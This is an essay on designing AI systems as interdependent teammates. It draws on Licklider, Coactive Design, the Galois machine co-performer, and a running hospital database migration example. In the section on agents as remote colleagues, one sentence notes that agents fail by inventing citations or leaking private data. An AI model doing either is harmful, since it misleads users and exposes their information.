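# Symbiotic intelligence: designing AI systems as interdependent teammates rather than single-interaction assistants

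## What symbiotic intelligence means

As a design goal, symbiotic intelligence means a partnership between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems in which each side depends on the other and adapts to it over time. The aim is for an AI system to work through a whole project as a member of the team, whereas a single-interaction assistant treats each request as a complete job and keeps no working relationship afterward.

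The American psychologist Licklider (1960) brought the biological word "symbiosis" into computing with *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, which begins with the fig tree. A single species of insect pollinates the tree, and the insect's larva lives and feeds in the tree's ovary, so the tree needs the insect to reproduce and the insect needs the tree for food. Licklider hoped that people and computers would come to depend on each other in the same way, but wrote that at present "there are no man-computer symbioses."

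Licklider wanted a partnership between people and machines in which each was good at what the other did badly. Two kinds of existing machines fell short of this. Some merely extended a person's arm or eye, and the operator supplied all the initiative. In the large control systems of the 1950s, designers had automated whatever they could and left people the jobs they could not automate.

The computers of 1960 solved problems that somebody had already formulated in full. Licklider imagined directing a battle with such a computer. The commander would formulate the problem one day, spend the next with a programmer, and receive a 20-foot sheet of numbers the following week, after the battle was over. Licklider wanted machines that could help while people were still formulating a problem, and that were fast enough to keep up with events. In 1957 he had also logged his own working hours, which he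 admitted was a sample of one. He found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs.

Licklider therefore divided the work between people and computers. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, judge the results and handle the rare situations for which no program existed. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test the models against data, run simulations and do the clerical work between decisions. Tong (2026) interprets this as a "co-equal" partnership in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of the field, but Licklider was more guarded. He wanted people to think with a computer as they think with a colleague, yet he gave the machine "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern-matching, and he had people set the goals "at least in the early years". He expected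 symbiosis to last only until machines outdid the brain at most things. He guessed that people would use it for 15 years, but said the figure could be 10 or 500.

### From assistants to teammates

Six decades later, the word returned in *Leveraging Manifold Learning and Relationship Equity Management for Symbiotic Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Dey, Karvonen and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Galois, a company in Portland, Oregon. The researchers wrote that the software assistants that now come with most phones and many household devices had made people more productive but still served "single interaction workflows". They wanted to get beyond "mere appliances". An appliance in this sense, such as a washing machine, performs a fixed function under a person's control, with no model of the person or of the wider task.

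They call the system they have in mind a machine co-performer. The more common name is AI teammate, meaning an AI system that takes a role in shared work and adjusts its actions to those of its partners. The name does not imply consciousness or equal authority. Dey and colleagues name three requirements for what the Galois design should do, along with an ability to assemble complicated workflows.

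Objective alignment means that the AI system pursues what its human partners want from their shared work. A system told to finish quickly may follow that instruction but miss its partners' objective by dropping records they need.

Trust calibration means matching a person's reliance on a system to how reliable the system is on the case at hand. Reliability can vary by case because the same system may be dependable with dates and poor with names. People trust a system too much if they accept every output and too little if they redo all its work. Dey and colleagues think most people start out with one of these faults because they are biased about the machine before they have used it.

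Common ground is what participants accept as true and believe the others accept too, so they can rely on it without saying it. Two colleagues who have agreed what "the Friday file" is can use the phrase without explaining it. Grounding is building, checking and repairing common ground through questions, acknowledgements and corrections.

All three are part of joint activity, in which participants intend to work together and must coordinate what they do. To keep such work coordinated, teams often hold an after-action review once a task is done, where they discuss what they expected, what happened and what should change. The hoped-for result is synergy, which means that a human-AI team does better than either the human or the AI would alone. This is a demanding standard because the team has to beat the stronger of the two.

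### Four kinds of interdependence

Interdependence is the degree to which one participant's results depend on what another does. Researchers who study human teams distinguish pooled, sequential, reciprocal and intensive interdependence, and a single project can involve all four. Suppose an engineer, an analyst and an AI agent (a system that can carry out a series of steps using software tools) have two weeks to move a hospital's appointment database to a new system.

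For the first two days the interdependence is pooled, meaning each member contributes to the result without interacting with the others. The engineer sets up the new servers, the analyst lists the reports that the clinics use, and the agent catalogues the old tables.

Interdependence becomes sequential when one member must act before another can. For example, an agent exports the records, an engineer loads them, and then an analyst checks the totals. A fault in the export carries over into the later steps.

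Merging duplicate patient records requires reciprocal interdependence, in which two team members pass work back and forth. The agent proposes a rule, and the analyst notices that it has merged a father and son who share a name and an address. The agent then produces a stricter rule, and the analyst checks again.

On the night of the switch to the new system, all three work as a unit, so the interdependence is intensive. One clinic's appointments appear an hour late. The engineer has to decide whether to halt the load while the analyst works out which other clinics have the fault and the agent tests corrections. What each one finds changes what the other two should do next.

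The scheme is much older than AI teammates. The organisation theorist James Thompson described pooled, serial (that is, sequential) and reciprocal interdependence in 1967, for departments within an organisation, and ranked them in that order from weakest to strongest. Victor and Blackburn (1987), in *Interdependence*, objected that a ranking gives no amounts. It cannot settle, for instance, whether three pooled links bind people more tightly than one reciprocal link. They proposed an index instead:

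Dependence of A on B = (F² + C²) / (R² + F² + C²)

R is how much A's own action changes A's results, F is how much B's action changes them regardless of what A does, and C is how much they depend on the two actions fitting together. The index runs from 0, complete independence, to 1, complete dependence. In an example with invented scores, A is the hospital analyst and B is the agent. When their work is pooled, R is 4, F and C are 0, and the index is 0. Once the analyst needs the agent's export, F is also 4, and the index rises to 16/32, or 0.5. When the two must agree on a merging rule, C is 4 as well, and the index reaches 32/48, or about 0.67. The scores are estimates of how much each outcome matters, so the index is only as accurate as those estimates.

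### One instruction, handled twice

On the fourth day, the engineer writes to the agent, "Clear out the old appointments before Friday's test." "Old" could mean every appointment before today, or only those past the hospital's limit for keeping records. "Clear out" could mean delete them, or just leave them out of the test copy.

A single-interaction assistant takes "old" in its most likely sense, deletes every past appointment from the working copy, and reports the number of rows. It has done the job well by that interpretation, but when the analyst uses the data on Friday to check a report on missed visits, the totals are wrong because last year's appointments are missing. A more careful assistant would have asked what "old" meant, as many do, but it would have used the answer only for that job, and the engineer would have to explain again the following week.

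An AI teammate would start from the project's history. On the second day the analyst asked for two years of past appointments, and on the third the engineer complained that the test server was short of space. So the agent proposes to leave anything older than two years out of the test copy and to delete nothing. It asks the engineer to confirm and copies the analyst. Through this exchange, called grounding, the two-year rule becomes common ground once the engineer agrees, and the agent applies it to the final load in the second week without asking again. Keeping the analyst's report intact is part of objective alignment. Flagging the few hundred rows whose dates the agent could not read reliably would help with trust calibration, because the engineer could check those and leave the rest alone. At an after-action review on Friday afternoon, the three might find that the rule should have covered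 cancelled appointments too, and change it.

Each question the agent asks takes some of the engineer's attention. If it asked for confirmation of everything, the work would take longer than doing it by hand.

An agent could spend ten hours alone on the hospital export and still be an assistant rather than a teammate, because it could treat the export as one complete job. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI, observes that current agents can revise plans and keep working until a long task is done, but typically start only in response to a request or other outside event. Ferreira reserves "symbiotic" for an agent that has a standing but revocable mandate from a person, keeps track of that person's situation, and adapts its help within authorised limits. An agent that completes one bounded task on request is "delegated". The distinction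 is useful, but it specifies at length what the agent owes the person and hardly addresses mutual dependence like the fig tree's.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Ferreira's sense of "symbiotic" is one of several in current use. Zahedi and Kambhampati (2021), in *Human-AI Symbiosis*, apply the word to nearly every kind of human-AI collaboration, including systems in which paid online workers supply answers to improve a machine's accuracy. *Position* (2026) introduces "symbiotic cognition", in which a person and an AI system form a single unit of knowing and constrain each other. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) uses the word in its full biological range, including parasitism. At one stage of that paper's model, the machine gains information while the person loses the ability to deal effectively with their own surroundings, whereas the fig tree and its insect both benefit. Tong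 found that writers often treat "symbiotic" and "augmented" intelligence as the same thing, while others insist on keeping such terms apart.

Related terms are no better defined. Berretta, Tausch and colleagues (2023), in *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, found no consistent definition of human-AI teaming. They describe co-existence, cooperation and collaboration as progressively closer forms of contact, and reserve "teaming" for the closest, which adds a social bond. Breckner, Neumayr and colleagues (2025), in *The Changing Nature of Human-AI Relations*, reviewed 658 publications and warned against using one term for different things and different terms for the same thing. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, point out that loose use of "human-in-the-loop" and "human-AI teaming" leaves it unclear what kind of oversight anyone intends. In November 2026,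 *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) still reported that the field lacked a unified definition even of collaboration.

### What experimenters have called a team

Loose terminology is a problem because the experiments it describes differ. For *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) collected papers up to April 2025 with the phrase "human-AI team" in the title or keywords. They kept the 53 papers that reported experiments with an AI, which covered 54 studies, and sorted the studies by interdependence, roles, leadership and communication. Five combinations of these features appeared in at least three studies each.

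| Cluster | Studies | Members | Interdependence | Roles | Leadership | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Assistant | 18 | One person, one AI | Sequential | Different | One leader | Along a hierarchy |
| Ad hoc Dependency | 11 | Three or more | Intensive | Different | Shared | Free |
| Ad hoc Forced Dependency | 6 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Different | One leader | Along a hierarchy |
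| Paired Equanimity | 4 | One person, one AI | Reciprocal | Interchangeable | Shared | Free |
| Group Equanimity | 3 | Three or more | Intensive | Interchangeable | Shared | Free |

In a typical AI Assistant study, a program suggests a label for a picture and a person makes the final choice. One Ad hoc Dependency study teamed an AI navigator with a human pilot and a human photographer on simulated reconnaissance flights. The "forced" teams have to interact because neither member can finish alone. In the cooking game *Overcooked*, for example, each controls only some of the steps. Paired Equanimity includes a person and an AI playing on the same side in *Rocket League*, a game of football played with cars, and Group Equanimity includes three or four people and an AI agreeing on quiz answers. The other 12 studies fitted none of the five clusters, and no study used pooled interdependence.

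The AI Assistant and Paired Equanimity clusters have almost nothing in common except the number of members. Findings about sharing the lead in *Rocket League* are therefore unlikely to help with labeling pictures, where the person always decides, and an average across both kinds of study would not describe either accurately. The hospital team on its last night looks most like the teams in the 11 Ad hoc Dependency studies. Results from the largest cluster apply to it only when its members pass work from one to the next in sequence.

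Hughes and Habli go further, suggesting that 25 of the studies, or 46 per cent, might not concern teams if a team requires an AI that has distinct abilities and that people see as a teammate. This definition would exclude the AI Assistant studies as tool use, and both Equanimity clusters because their members do the same job. Excluding the Equanimity clusters seems too strict, since two nurses on a ward can swap duties and still be a team, but excluding the AI Assistant studies is harder to dispute.

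The method calls for some caution because the first author did the coding alone and the search missed papers that use other terms, such as "human-autonomy teaming". Hughes and Habli also labelled 14 of the 18 AI Assistant studies "long term" because the job would be ongoing in real life, so the label does not mean that anyone observed the human and AI together for long. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) has more direct figures on this. Of the 50 works it reviewed, 23 used single-shot designs in which neither side adapted, 11 observed people and machines beyond one episode, and seven showed both sides adapting to each other. Those seven come closest to symbiotic intelligence as its advocates define it.

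### Three positions

People disagree about whether to pursue this goal. Advocates want to build AI teammates because they think complicated work needs partners who can coordinate and adjust to one another. Critics such as the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in a tradition that goes back to Douglas Engelbart's work in 1962, want to build better tools and keep them firmly under human control. Others would delegate whole tasks to AI and judge the finished work, which would make much of the coordination unnecessary. At the hospital, advocates of teammates would have the agent work alongside the engineer and the analyst for the full two weeks. Shneiderman's side would give those two people a powerful migration program to operate. Advocates of delegation would have the agent move the database by itself and the hospital inspect the result.

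## The case for building interdependent teammates

The case for AI teammates begins with what people need from one another when they work together. In 2004 the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues David Woods, Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and Paul Feltovich set out ten challenges in making automation a "team player". They started from an agreement they called the Basic Compact. People who enter into it agree to work together, put some of their short-term aims aside for the shared work, correct misunderstandings when they notice them, and tell the others if they can no longer do their part.

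The agreement is usually tacit. Drivers on a busy road follow one, although each only wants to arrive safely. A driver rushing to an emergency may switch on the hazard lights to warn others not to expect normal behaviour. Problems arise when someone drops out without signalling, because the others keep relying on them. In the hospital migration, an agent that ran out of disk space halfway through the export and stopped without telling the engineer would break the Compact, and the engineer might load half the records believing they were all there.

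Members of a team must also be able to predict one another, direct one another and maintain common ground. Klein and his colleagues saw how much effort this can take at an army exercise, where news of a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to make sure.

### Ten challenges for a machine team player

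Three of the ten challenges concern the agreement and the goals behind it. An agent has to keep its side of the Basic Compact, negotiate goals when circumstances change, and plan in a way that lets its partners contribute. Conventional planning software took in a set of goals and returned a complete plan, with no negotiation in between. If the hospital decided to keep a Saturday clinic open during the switch, such a planner could only start again from new goals, while a team member would ask whether the clinic or the deadline mattered more.

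Another four challenges concern how well partners understand each other. An agent needs an adequate model of what people are trying to do and whether they are in difficulty. It also has to behave predictably, make its own state and intentions obvious, and interpret the signals that people give. Pilots of highly automated airliners have sometimes wondered what the flight system was doing, why, and what it would do next. Klein and his colleagues noticed that the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder it may be for the operator to predict. Mutual adaptation is central to symbiotic intelligence, so its advocates have to manage this trade-off.

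Directability means that people can change what an agent does as conditions and priorities change. One way to provide it is through policies, explicit limits that people can tighten or loosen while the system runs, without rewriting its code. The hospital's engineer might let the agent correct misspelled dates but not delete records, then forbid date corrections too after finding several bad ones.

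The remaining two challenges are managing attention and limiting the time and effort that coordination takes. When ice on a wing makes an aircraft's lift uneven, automation can compensate without the crew noticing. Once the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, the crew may have to take over late and unprepared. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but such alarms tend to go off too early or too late. More frequent reports would not solve the problem either, because every signal takes time and attention away from someone else's work.

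Klein and his colleagues did not believe that any existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They thought some agents might eventually take part as a young child or a novice does, interpreting language literally and anticipating badly. Today's language models handle loosely worded requests much better than that. It is harder to say whether a machine can truly take on an obligation, but a design team can set that question aside, because an agent that reliably reports its own failures gives its partners most of what they need from that commitment.

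### The quarrel with levels of automation

Engineers had long divided work between people and machines by level of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up the best-known scale in 1978, after studying remotely operated underwater robots. At the first of its ten levels, the computer offers no help. At the fifth, it carries out its own suggestion if a person approves, and at the tenth, it decides everything and ignores the person. Later designers built systems that changed levels while running.

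Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, argued that Sheridan and Verplank's autonomy scale is a poor guide to designing a team. One reason is that "autonomy" has two senses. A machine is self-sufficient if it can do a job without help, and self-directed if it is free from outside control. A machine that could do an entire job by itself but acts only when told to is fully autonomous in the first sense and not at all in the second, and a single number hides the difference. The number also depends on how broadly one defines the job. Some of the cars in the Urban Challenge, a race run by the US military research agency DARPA, found their way around a course unaided, but none could have gone out for groceries. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for "a single elemental decisive step", and Sheridan later said that people took it more seriously than he had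 expected.

The more practical objection is that a higher level of automation can remove something people were relying on. Suppose a computer lists the options and waits until a person asks it to choose one. A redesign that lets it choose immediately saves a step, but the person no longer sees the options and cannot influence the choice. The scale records only the added automation, not this loss. Johnson and colleagues connect this with the "substitution myth", the mistaken belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged. The scale is still a convenient way to describe who makes the final decision, but designers cannot use it to determine what the person and the machine need from each other.

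### Coactive Design

The same group developed an alternative that starts from interdependence. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes hard interdependence, where one party cannot do the job without the other, from soft interdependence, where it could manage alone but would do better with help. "Watch your step" and "I'm running late" are examples of soft interdependence, because the work can go on without them, but less well. In the group's experience, great teams often differ from good ones in how they handle this optional help.

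Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues describe a small pilot study in an earlier paper, also called *Coactive Design*. They had 12 people, in teams of two to eight, collect coloured blocks from nine rooms in a set order. Each player could see only the room they were in, but all could talk freely. About 60 per cent of what they said was progress reports and news about where blocks were, and the share rose as the order became more complicated. The teams included no machines, so the study doesn't show whether people would want the same information from an agent.

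To support both kinds of interdependence, Coactive Design asks for three properties:

- **Observability:** each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what it knows about the task.
- **Predictability:** each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it.
- **Directability:** each can influence what the other does, by anything from a command to a warning.

All three properties apply in both directions, so a person's advice on a route does not help a robot whose navigation software cannot accept it. Johnson and colleagues want enough of each property to support the chosen relationships, and warn that too much information can be as harmful as too little. Their method does not directly address the last of the ten challenges, the time and effort that coordination takes.

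Every remedy can create a new need. A blind person who depends on a guide dog to get around safely, for example, then needs a way to tell the dog where to go.

### An interdependence analysis of the hospital project

The method's main tool is a table. Designers break the job into subtasks and list what each one requires. They then rate each team member as the one doing the work, colouring the cell green if that member can do it, yellow if it can but not quite reliably, orange if it can do only part, and red if it can't do it at all. Further columns rate whether the other members could give essential help, make the work more reliable or more efficient, or add nothing. The designers use these ratings to work out what each member has to see, predict and be able to change.

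The following table applies a simplified version to the hospital database, with invented but plausible abilities.

| Subtask | Who can do it alone | Who can help | What each must see | What each must be able to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue the old tables | Agent | Analyst, who knows what disused tables were for | Analyst: tables the agent could not identify | Analyst: the agent's labels |
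| Export the records | Agent, apart from some unclear dates | Engineer, who can check the originals | Engineer: the doubtful rows. Agent: free space on the server | Engineer: the dates and the timing of the export |
| Merge duplicate patients | Nobody: the agent makes mistakes and the analyst is too slow | Agent and analyst help each other | Analyst: sample pairs before the merge. Agent: rejected pairs, with reasons | Analyst: the rule, and any merge already made |
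| Check the clinics' totals | Analyst | Agent, which can recount faster | Analyst: rows the agent left out. Agent: the list of reports | Analyst: what the export includes |
| Decide whether to halt the load | Engineer | Analyst and agent, who can report faults | Engineer: faults by clinic, and the time left to turn back. Others: the decision | Engineer: halt or resume. Agent: pause its own step and ask |

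Merging is the one subtask that nobody can do alone, so it deserves the most design work. The analyst needs a screen of sample pairs and a way to undo a merge. The agent has to show the samples every time before it proceeds, because the analyst cannot plan around a check that happens only sometimes. If the hospital automated the merge completely, the analyst would no longer see the pairs, and the father and son who share a name and address might stay merged until one of them went to a clinic. Cataloguing, by contrast, needs little more than a list of the tables the agent had trouble with.

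The analysis depends on accurate ratings, and ratings go out of date. If the agent became reliable at merging, its hard dependence on the analyst would become a soft one, and the screen of samples might waste the analyst's time. Johnson and colleagues accept that the table has to change as the design changes.

They tried the method in DARPA's Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries operated a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. The robot had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose to a tap, and drive a car. DARPA restricted the data link to encourage autonomous robots, but the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Johnson works, accepted the penalty and kept its operator closely involved. The team came first with 52 of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39.

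The hose-grasping task shows what the analysis contributed. The team first recorded a successful grasp and had the robot replay it as a script. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not verify its own grip and the script gave the operator no chance to do so. The team then displayed each step before the robot performed it, and finally let the operator change, repeat or skip steps. Over five runs the operator used about 50 scripts, and only half ran without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered each time.

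One team's victory cannot show how much of the result was due to the method and how much to the people using it. The winners had also put much work into a reliable walking algorithm, and they concede that a creative designer could have invented the same displays without Coactive Design. The robot was also hardly a colleague, since much of the success came from giving a skilled operator very good controls.

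### Teaming intelligence

Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, extended the argument from robots to AI in general. It runs roughly as follows:

1. In all but the simplest systems, people remain involved. They set the goals, watch for anomalies and take over when the machine fails.
2. The results therefore depend on both the people and the machine, however capable the machine is.
3. A more capable machine takes on more complicated work, which gives people more to follow, anticipate and correct.
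4. If designers neglect this interdependence, people have to make up for it with extra staff, training or expertise, and the system may disappoint even though the machine does what its makers promised.
5. Managing interdependence takes knowledge of who needs what from whom, skills such as reporting one's state or asking for help, and the judgement to use them at the right moment. Being good at the task itself does not supply these.

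Johnson and Vera conclude that AI needs "teaming intelligence" as well as competence at its task. They compare this to music, where playing a piece as a duet takes more than two people who can each play it solo. They argue that teaming should affect which abilities developers build and how they build them, rather than being a module added at the end.

The second step follows from the first, but the first, third and fourth are empirical claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. To show that people remain important, Johnson and Vera cite a 2013 study in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. They also compare Tesla, which had designed its driver assistance around a person at the wheel and had been selling cars for years, with Waymo, which aimed to remove the driver and at the time had no commercial product. That comparison is now out of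 date, since Waymo carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. People still have a role, because Waymo's remote staff advise cars in confusing situations, but it is much smaller than a driver's.

Johnson and Vera's main example of neglected interdependence is the US Navy's littoral combat ship, which had so much automation that it was supposed to almost sail itself. Its crew was about a third the size of a frigate's, as planned, but the ship achieved about a third of a frigate's mission goals, so output per sailor had not improved. The sailors also needed 18 months of training, compared with six for other crews, and their average age was 30, compared with 21 across the navy. These figures show that automation can shift work instead of removing it. They are weaker evidence that poor teaming was the cause, because Johnson and Vera had no data on how much effort the designers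 had put into teaming and assumed it was small.

The fifth step has since gained some support. According to *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026), Davidson and colleagues found in 2025 that AI models that perform well alone can do worse when they have to collaborate, as we would expect if collaboration were a separate ability. But those models were collaborating with each other, and a model that coordinates badly with another model might still work well with a person who makes up for its faults.

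### A teammate, or a better interface?

Even if all five steps hold, a well-designed tool might be enough. Johnson and Vera's own examples can support either view. They credit a later model of the Roomba robot vacuum with better teaming because its owner can see a map of what it has cleaned, get a message when it finishes, and schedule its next run, all of which are ordinary features of a good appliance.

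Their account of a planning system for NASA's Mars rovers is more persuasive. Engineers entered each day's activities and constraints, typically 500 to 700 of each, and pressed a button marked "Plan All". The software rearranged everything to produce an optimal schedule, so the engineers could hardly check or modify the result. They called it "the blender", and the mission nearly abandoned it. The engineers asked for a way to pin activities in place. Specialists in human-computer interaction added one, then realised that it did not address the real problem. A new algorithm solved that problem by improving the plan while moving the engineers' choices as little as possible. NASA later used the system for other Mars missions and for planning work on the International Space Station.

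So a better interface was not enough, and the algorithm also had to fit the way people worked. But the successful planner was a tool whose designers had understood its users. It had no Basic Compact with the engineers and no model of their intentions. The example is therefore stronger evidence for designing for interdependence than for building a teammate.

Advocates can reply that designers knew in advance what the Mars engineers needed, which is not always possible. Johnson and Vera complain that most systems have their interdependencies fixed when somebody writes the code, so they cannot adjust when roles or circumstances change. At the hospital, a review screen may be all that merging requires, because the analyst always needs to see the same thing. On the night of the switch, no designer can list beforehand which fault will matter to whom. An agent that can work out that the engineer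 should hear about the late clinic now, and about a misspelled street name tomorrow, can do what a fixed display cannot. How much a job needs a teammate therefore depends on how far the designers can foresee the team's interdependencies.

### The agent as a remote colleague

The current case concerns agents that run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest designing such an agent as a "remote human collaborator" in *From Human-Human Collaboration to Human-Agent Collaboration*, a proposal for a research workshop in Barcelona that April. People working remotely or with an agent communicate mostly through text or voice, so they have to state what a colleague at the next desk would notice. Researchers have studied remote teams for decades, and Yao and colleagues want to apply the findings about trust, awareness and common ground to work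 with agents.

*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (2026) describes text as a "lean" channel that often obscures an agent's reasoning, the limits of its abilities and its uncertainty. The remedies, familiar from remote work, are to show who is working on what, acknowledge messages, and state plans before acting on them. Many agents also do not yet meet the standard of a teammate. *Humans' ALMANAC* (2026), which introduces a dataset on human collaboration, observes that in many current uses agents respond to instructions without actively inferring what their partners intend as the work develops.

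Yao and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an agent, unlike a remote colleague, has no body, no life outside the project and no reputation to lose. They also acknowledge that agents fail in unfamiliar ways, such as inventing citations or leaking private data. Johnson and Vera warn against seeing a machine perform one task and assuming it knows everything that a person who could do the task would know, and comparing agents to colleagues may encourage this mistake. For example, a colleague who writes an excellent summary has normally read the document, but this needs checking with an agent. In other respects the comparison understates what an agent could do, since it could keep a permanent record of where each piece of information came from, which few human teams manage. Yao and colleagues call the idea a "generative heuristic", meaning a source of design ideas that does not have to be accurate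 in every detail.

An early experiment shows why findings about remote teams need retesting with AI agents. In *Through the Lens of Human-Human Collaboration*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted a game in which players make and trade shapes. Each player needs shapes that others can make more cheaply, so they have to deal with one another. Each of the 16 participants played with five agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, instead of other people. The experimenters expected, from research on remote work, that removing chat would reduce reciprocity and trust and increase the workload. Yet without chat, participants completed more trades and ended with more money, an average of $406 against $366. Talking to the agents seems to have distracted them from trading.

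The difference was smaller than the typical variation between players in either condition, and the game tests bargaining more than teamwork because people in it try to enrich themselves. When the researchers instead removed a dashboard showing what the other players were doing, the people earned about the same, but the agents' average fell from $254 to $218. These results suggest that a channel that helps people work with each other may not help them work with an agent, and that people and agents may need different information. Neither result refutes the comparison with a remote colleague.

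*Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. It sets out 24 guidelines for agents, the people who work with them, team designers and employers, based on a workshop with 15 experts and a review of 93 papers. One of the researchers, Catholijn Jonker, had also helped develop Coactive Design. The workshop's experts insisted that the relationship is inherently asymmetric, so the guidelines assign separate duties to the agent and the people instead of describing the team as a whole. For instance, an agent should say what it can and cannot do, while the employer should train its staff and audit the team.

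More experts then judged the guidelines against four imagined failures. They found every guideline relevant to a coding assistant and a legal assistant, but had doubts about a health assistant and especially about a travel assistant. One asked about the traveller, "Who is the team here?" The experts were rating written scenarios, and nobody has yet shown that teams which follow the guidelines do better. Still, their doubts fit the logic of interdependence, since someone booking a single trip has little to gain from an agent that learns how they work. Building a partnership is worth the effort only if there is more work to share.

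## The Galois design for a machine teammate

In Coactive Design, people work out in advance what a machine and its partners will need from one another. The Galois researchers wanted the machine to do part of that analysis itself. In Dey and colleagues' 2023 paper, a machine co-performer plans a task with a person, predicts how well the two will do, and discusses the result with that person afterwards.

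### Executive functions and a sense of self

In psychology, executive functions are the processes people use to monitor and control their own thinking. In 2000, Akira Miyake and colleagues showed experimentally that three of them are separable: switching between tasks, updating what one has in mind, and suppressing a habitual response. Dey and colleagues want to equip software with counterparts, which they call artificial executive functions.

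The most fully described part of the design is a working memory. It stores how the co-performer and each human partner have done together, and what the co-performer had expected. The co-performer compares this record with its solo work and with simulations of what it would have done alone in similar conditions. This can expose a weakness that teamwork hides. For example, if a pilot always corrects the co-performer's course near balloons, the flights go well, and only the simulation shows that the co-performer would have flown too close.

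"Working memory" is a loose label here, since human working memory holds information for seconds and a history of past missions is more like long-term memory. Dey and colleagues call the system's executive functions "nascent" and do not explain how it would suppress a habitual response.

They also want the co-performer to have a "mission-bound" sense of self, meaning it can monitor what it is doing for a particular mission and explain why. Theory of mind is the counterpart for other people, a model of the partner as someone whose beliefs and goals may differ from the machine's. In slides from July 2023, Dey and colleagues find a prototype of both in a diagram of the team's tasks and in the labels on the functions that carry them out.

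It is also less than some earlier researchers meant by self-awareness. *Report on DARPA Workshop on Self-Aware Computer Systems*, by Amir, Anderson and Chaudhri, summarises a 2004 meeting that the Galois paper cites. They thought that self-monitoring and self-explanation were not enough for self-awareness, and noted that operating systems and insects monitor themselves too. A self-aware system would need a model of its own history, abilities and goals that it could use in general reasoning. In one of their examples, a fish cannot review how it swam to swim better next time, but a self-aware swimming robot could. The Galois design comes closest to that standard in its after-action review, where the co-performer uses its record to choose what to practise.

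### Criteria written for computer chips

Dey and colleagues argue that their system meets five criteria for self-aware AI, which they attribute to DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory. The criteria come from MIT's 2009 report *Self-Aware Computing*. DARPA sponsored the report and the laboratory published it, with a notice that its conclusions were not necessarily official policy. Agarwal and Harrod (2006) had already listed the same five properties for an "organic computer". The MIT researchers were trying to make processors, memory caches and operating systems more efficient and reliable, so Dey and colleagues had to reinterpret each criterion for a team.

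| Criterion | Example from MIT | Galois version |
|---|---|---|
| Introspective | A processor counts how often its cache lacks the data it needs | The co-performer predicts its own results and the team's |
| Adaptive | A chip moves processing power between two video streams as their complexity changes | The co-performer assembles a workflow to suit the task |
| Self-healing | A chip sends messages around a faulty link | The partners review a failure and train again |
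| Goal-oriented | A radio keeps up a set bit rate using as little energy as possible | The co-performer tracks the goals of the machine, the person and the team |
| Approximate | A computation uses 2 bits of precision where 64 are unnecessary | The co-performer replaces a slow calculation with a faster, rougher one |

A computer chip could meet all five of the original criteria without ever having a human partner, so meeting them is poor evidence that a system is a teammate. Approximation is still useful to a team, because a pilot may need a rough answer in seconds more than an exact one in ten minutes. The Galois system would get such answers from surrogate models, which learn to imitate a simulation using much less computation. A surrogate model could have helped Licklider's commander, who received his numbers after the battle was over.

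### One flight through the system

The paper's main example is a flight through contested airspace. The aircraft must approach areas of interest while staying clear of intruders and balloons. Coming closer to another object than the permitted minimum is called loss of separation.

The co-performer starts with its input data and a goal, in this case a plan for moving through the airspace. Labels describe what the data mean, any constraints, and the error and confidence that the person expects. The co-performer uses ORCA, Galois's open-source workflow software, to fill in the steps between the data and the goal. Each available function is packaged in a container so that it can run on different computers, and has labels for what it takes in, what it does and what it returns. For example, a type label might show that a function returns a list of numbers, and a semantic label might show that those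 numbers are altitudes.

The co-performer joins functions whose labels fit together and looks for the combination with the highest confidence of success and the lowest risk of failure. For the flight, it first adds a filter that splits the incoming data into three parallel paths. It then adds functions that identify the intruders and balloons, estimate the risk of loss of separation from each, and combine those risks with the areas of interest to make a plan. The finished diagram is a joint activity graph, which shows the tasks, how they depend on each other, and which ones the partners can share.

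Either partner can do any of four tasks: identifying the intruders, estimating the risk from intruders, estimating the risk from balloons, and making the final plan. A pilot could identify the intruders and leave the rest to the machine. Both partners return their answers in the same data format, so each step works the same way no matter who did the previous one.

This flexibility is the most attractive part of the design, but it risks repeating the substitution myth. A pilot who identifies an intruder by eye may also notice that it seems to be in trouble, and a format with no place for that observation would lose it. The graph also covers less than an interdependence analysis. It shows who can do a task, but a designer still has to work out what the other partner should be able to see and change during it.

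### Expectations and faults

Before the flight, the co-performer sets three expectations. It estimates from its training and validation data how well it would do alone, including whether it could score well without losing separation. From its record of earlier work with this pilot, it then predicts whether the pair will do better than, worse than or about as well as it would alone. Finally, it predicts how much each of its functions would gain from more training with the pilot, allowing for diminishing returns.

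The system does not compare joint performance with the pilot's solo performance, so it could report an improvement where there was no synergy. It also has no record of joint performance with a new pilot. Dey and colleagues would address this through repeated joint training exercises for person and machine. They cite Air Force research from 1999 that found earlier joint training to be among the strongest influences on a team's success, and they theorize that this finding extends from human teams to teams that include machines.

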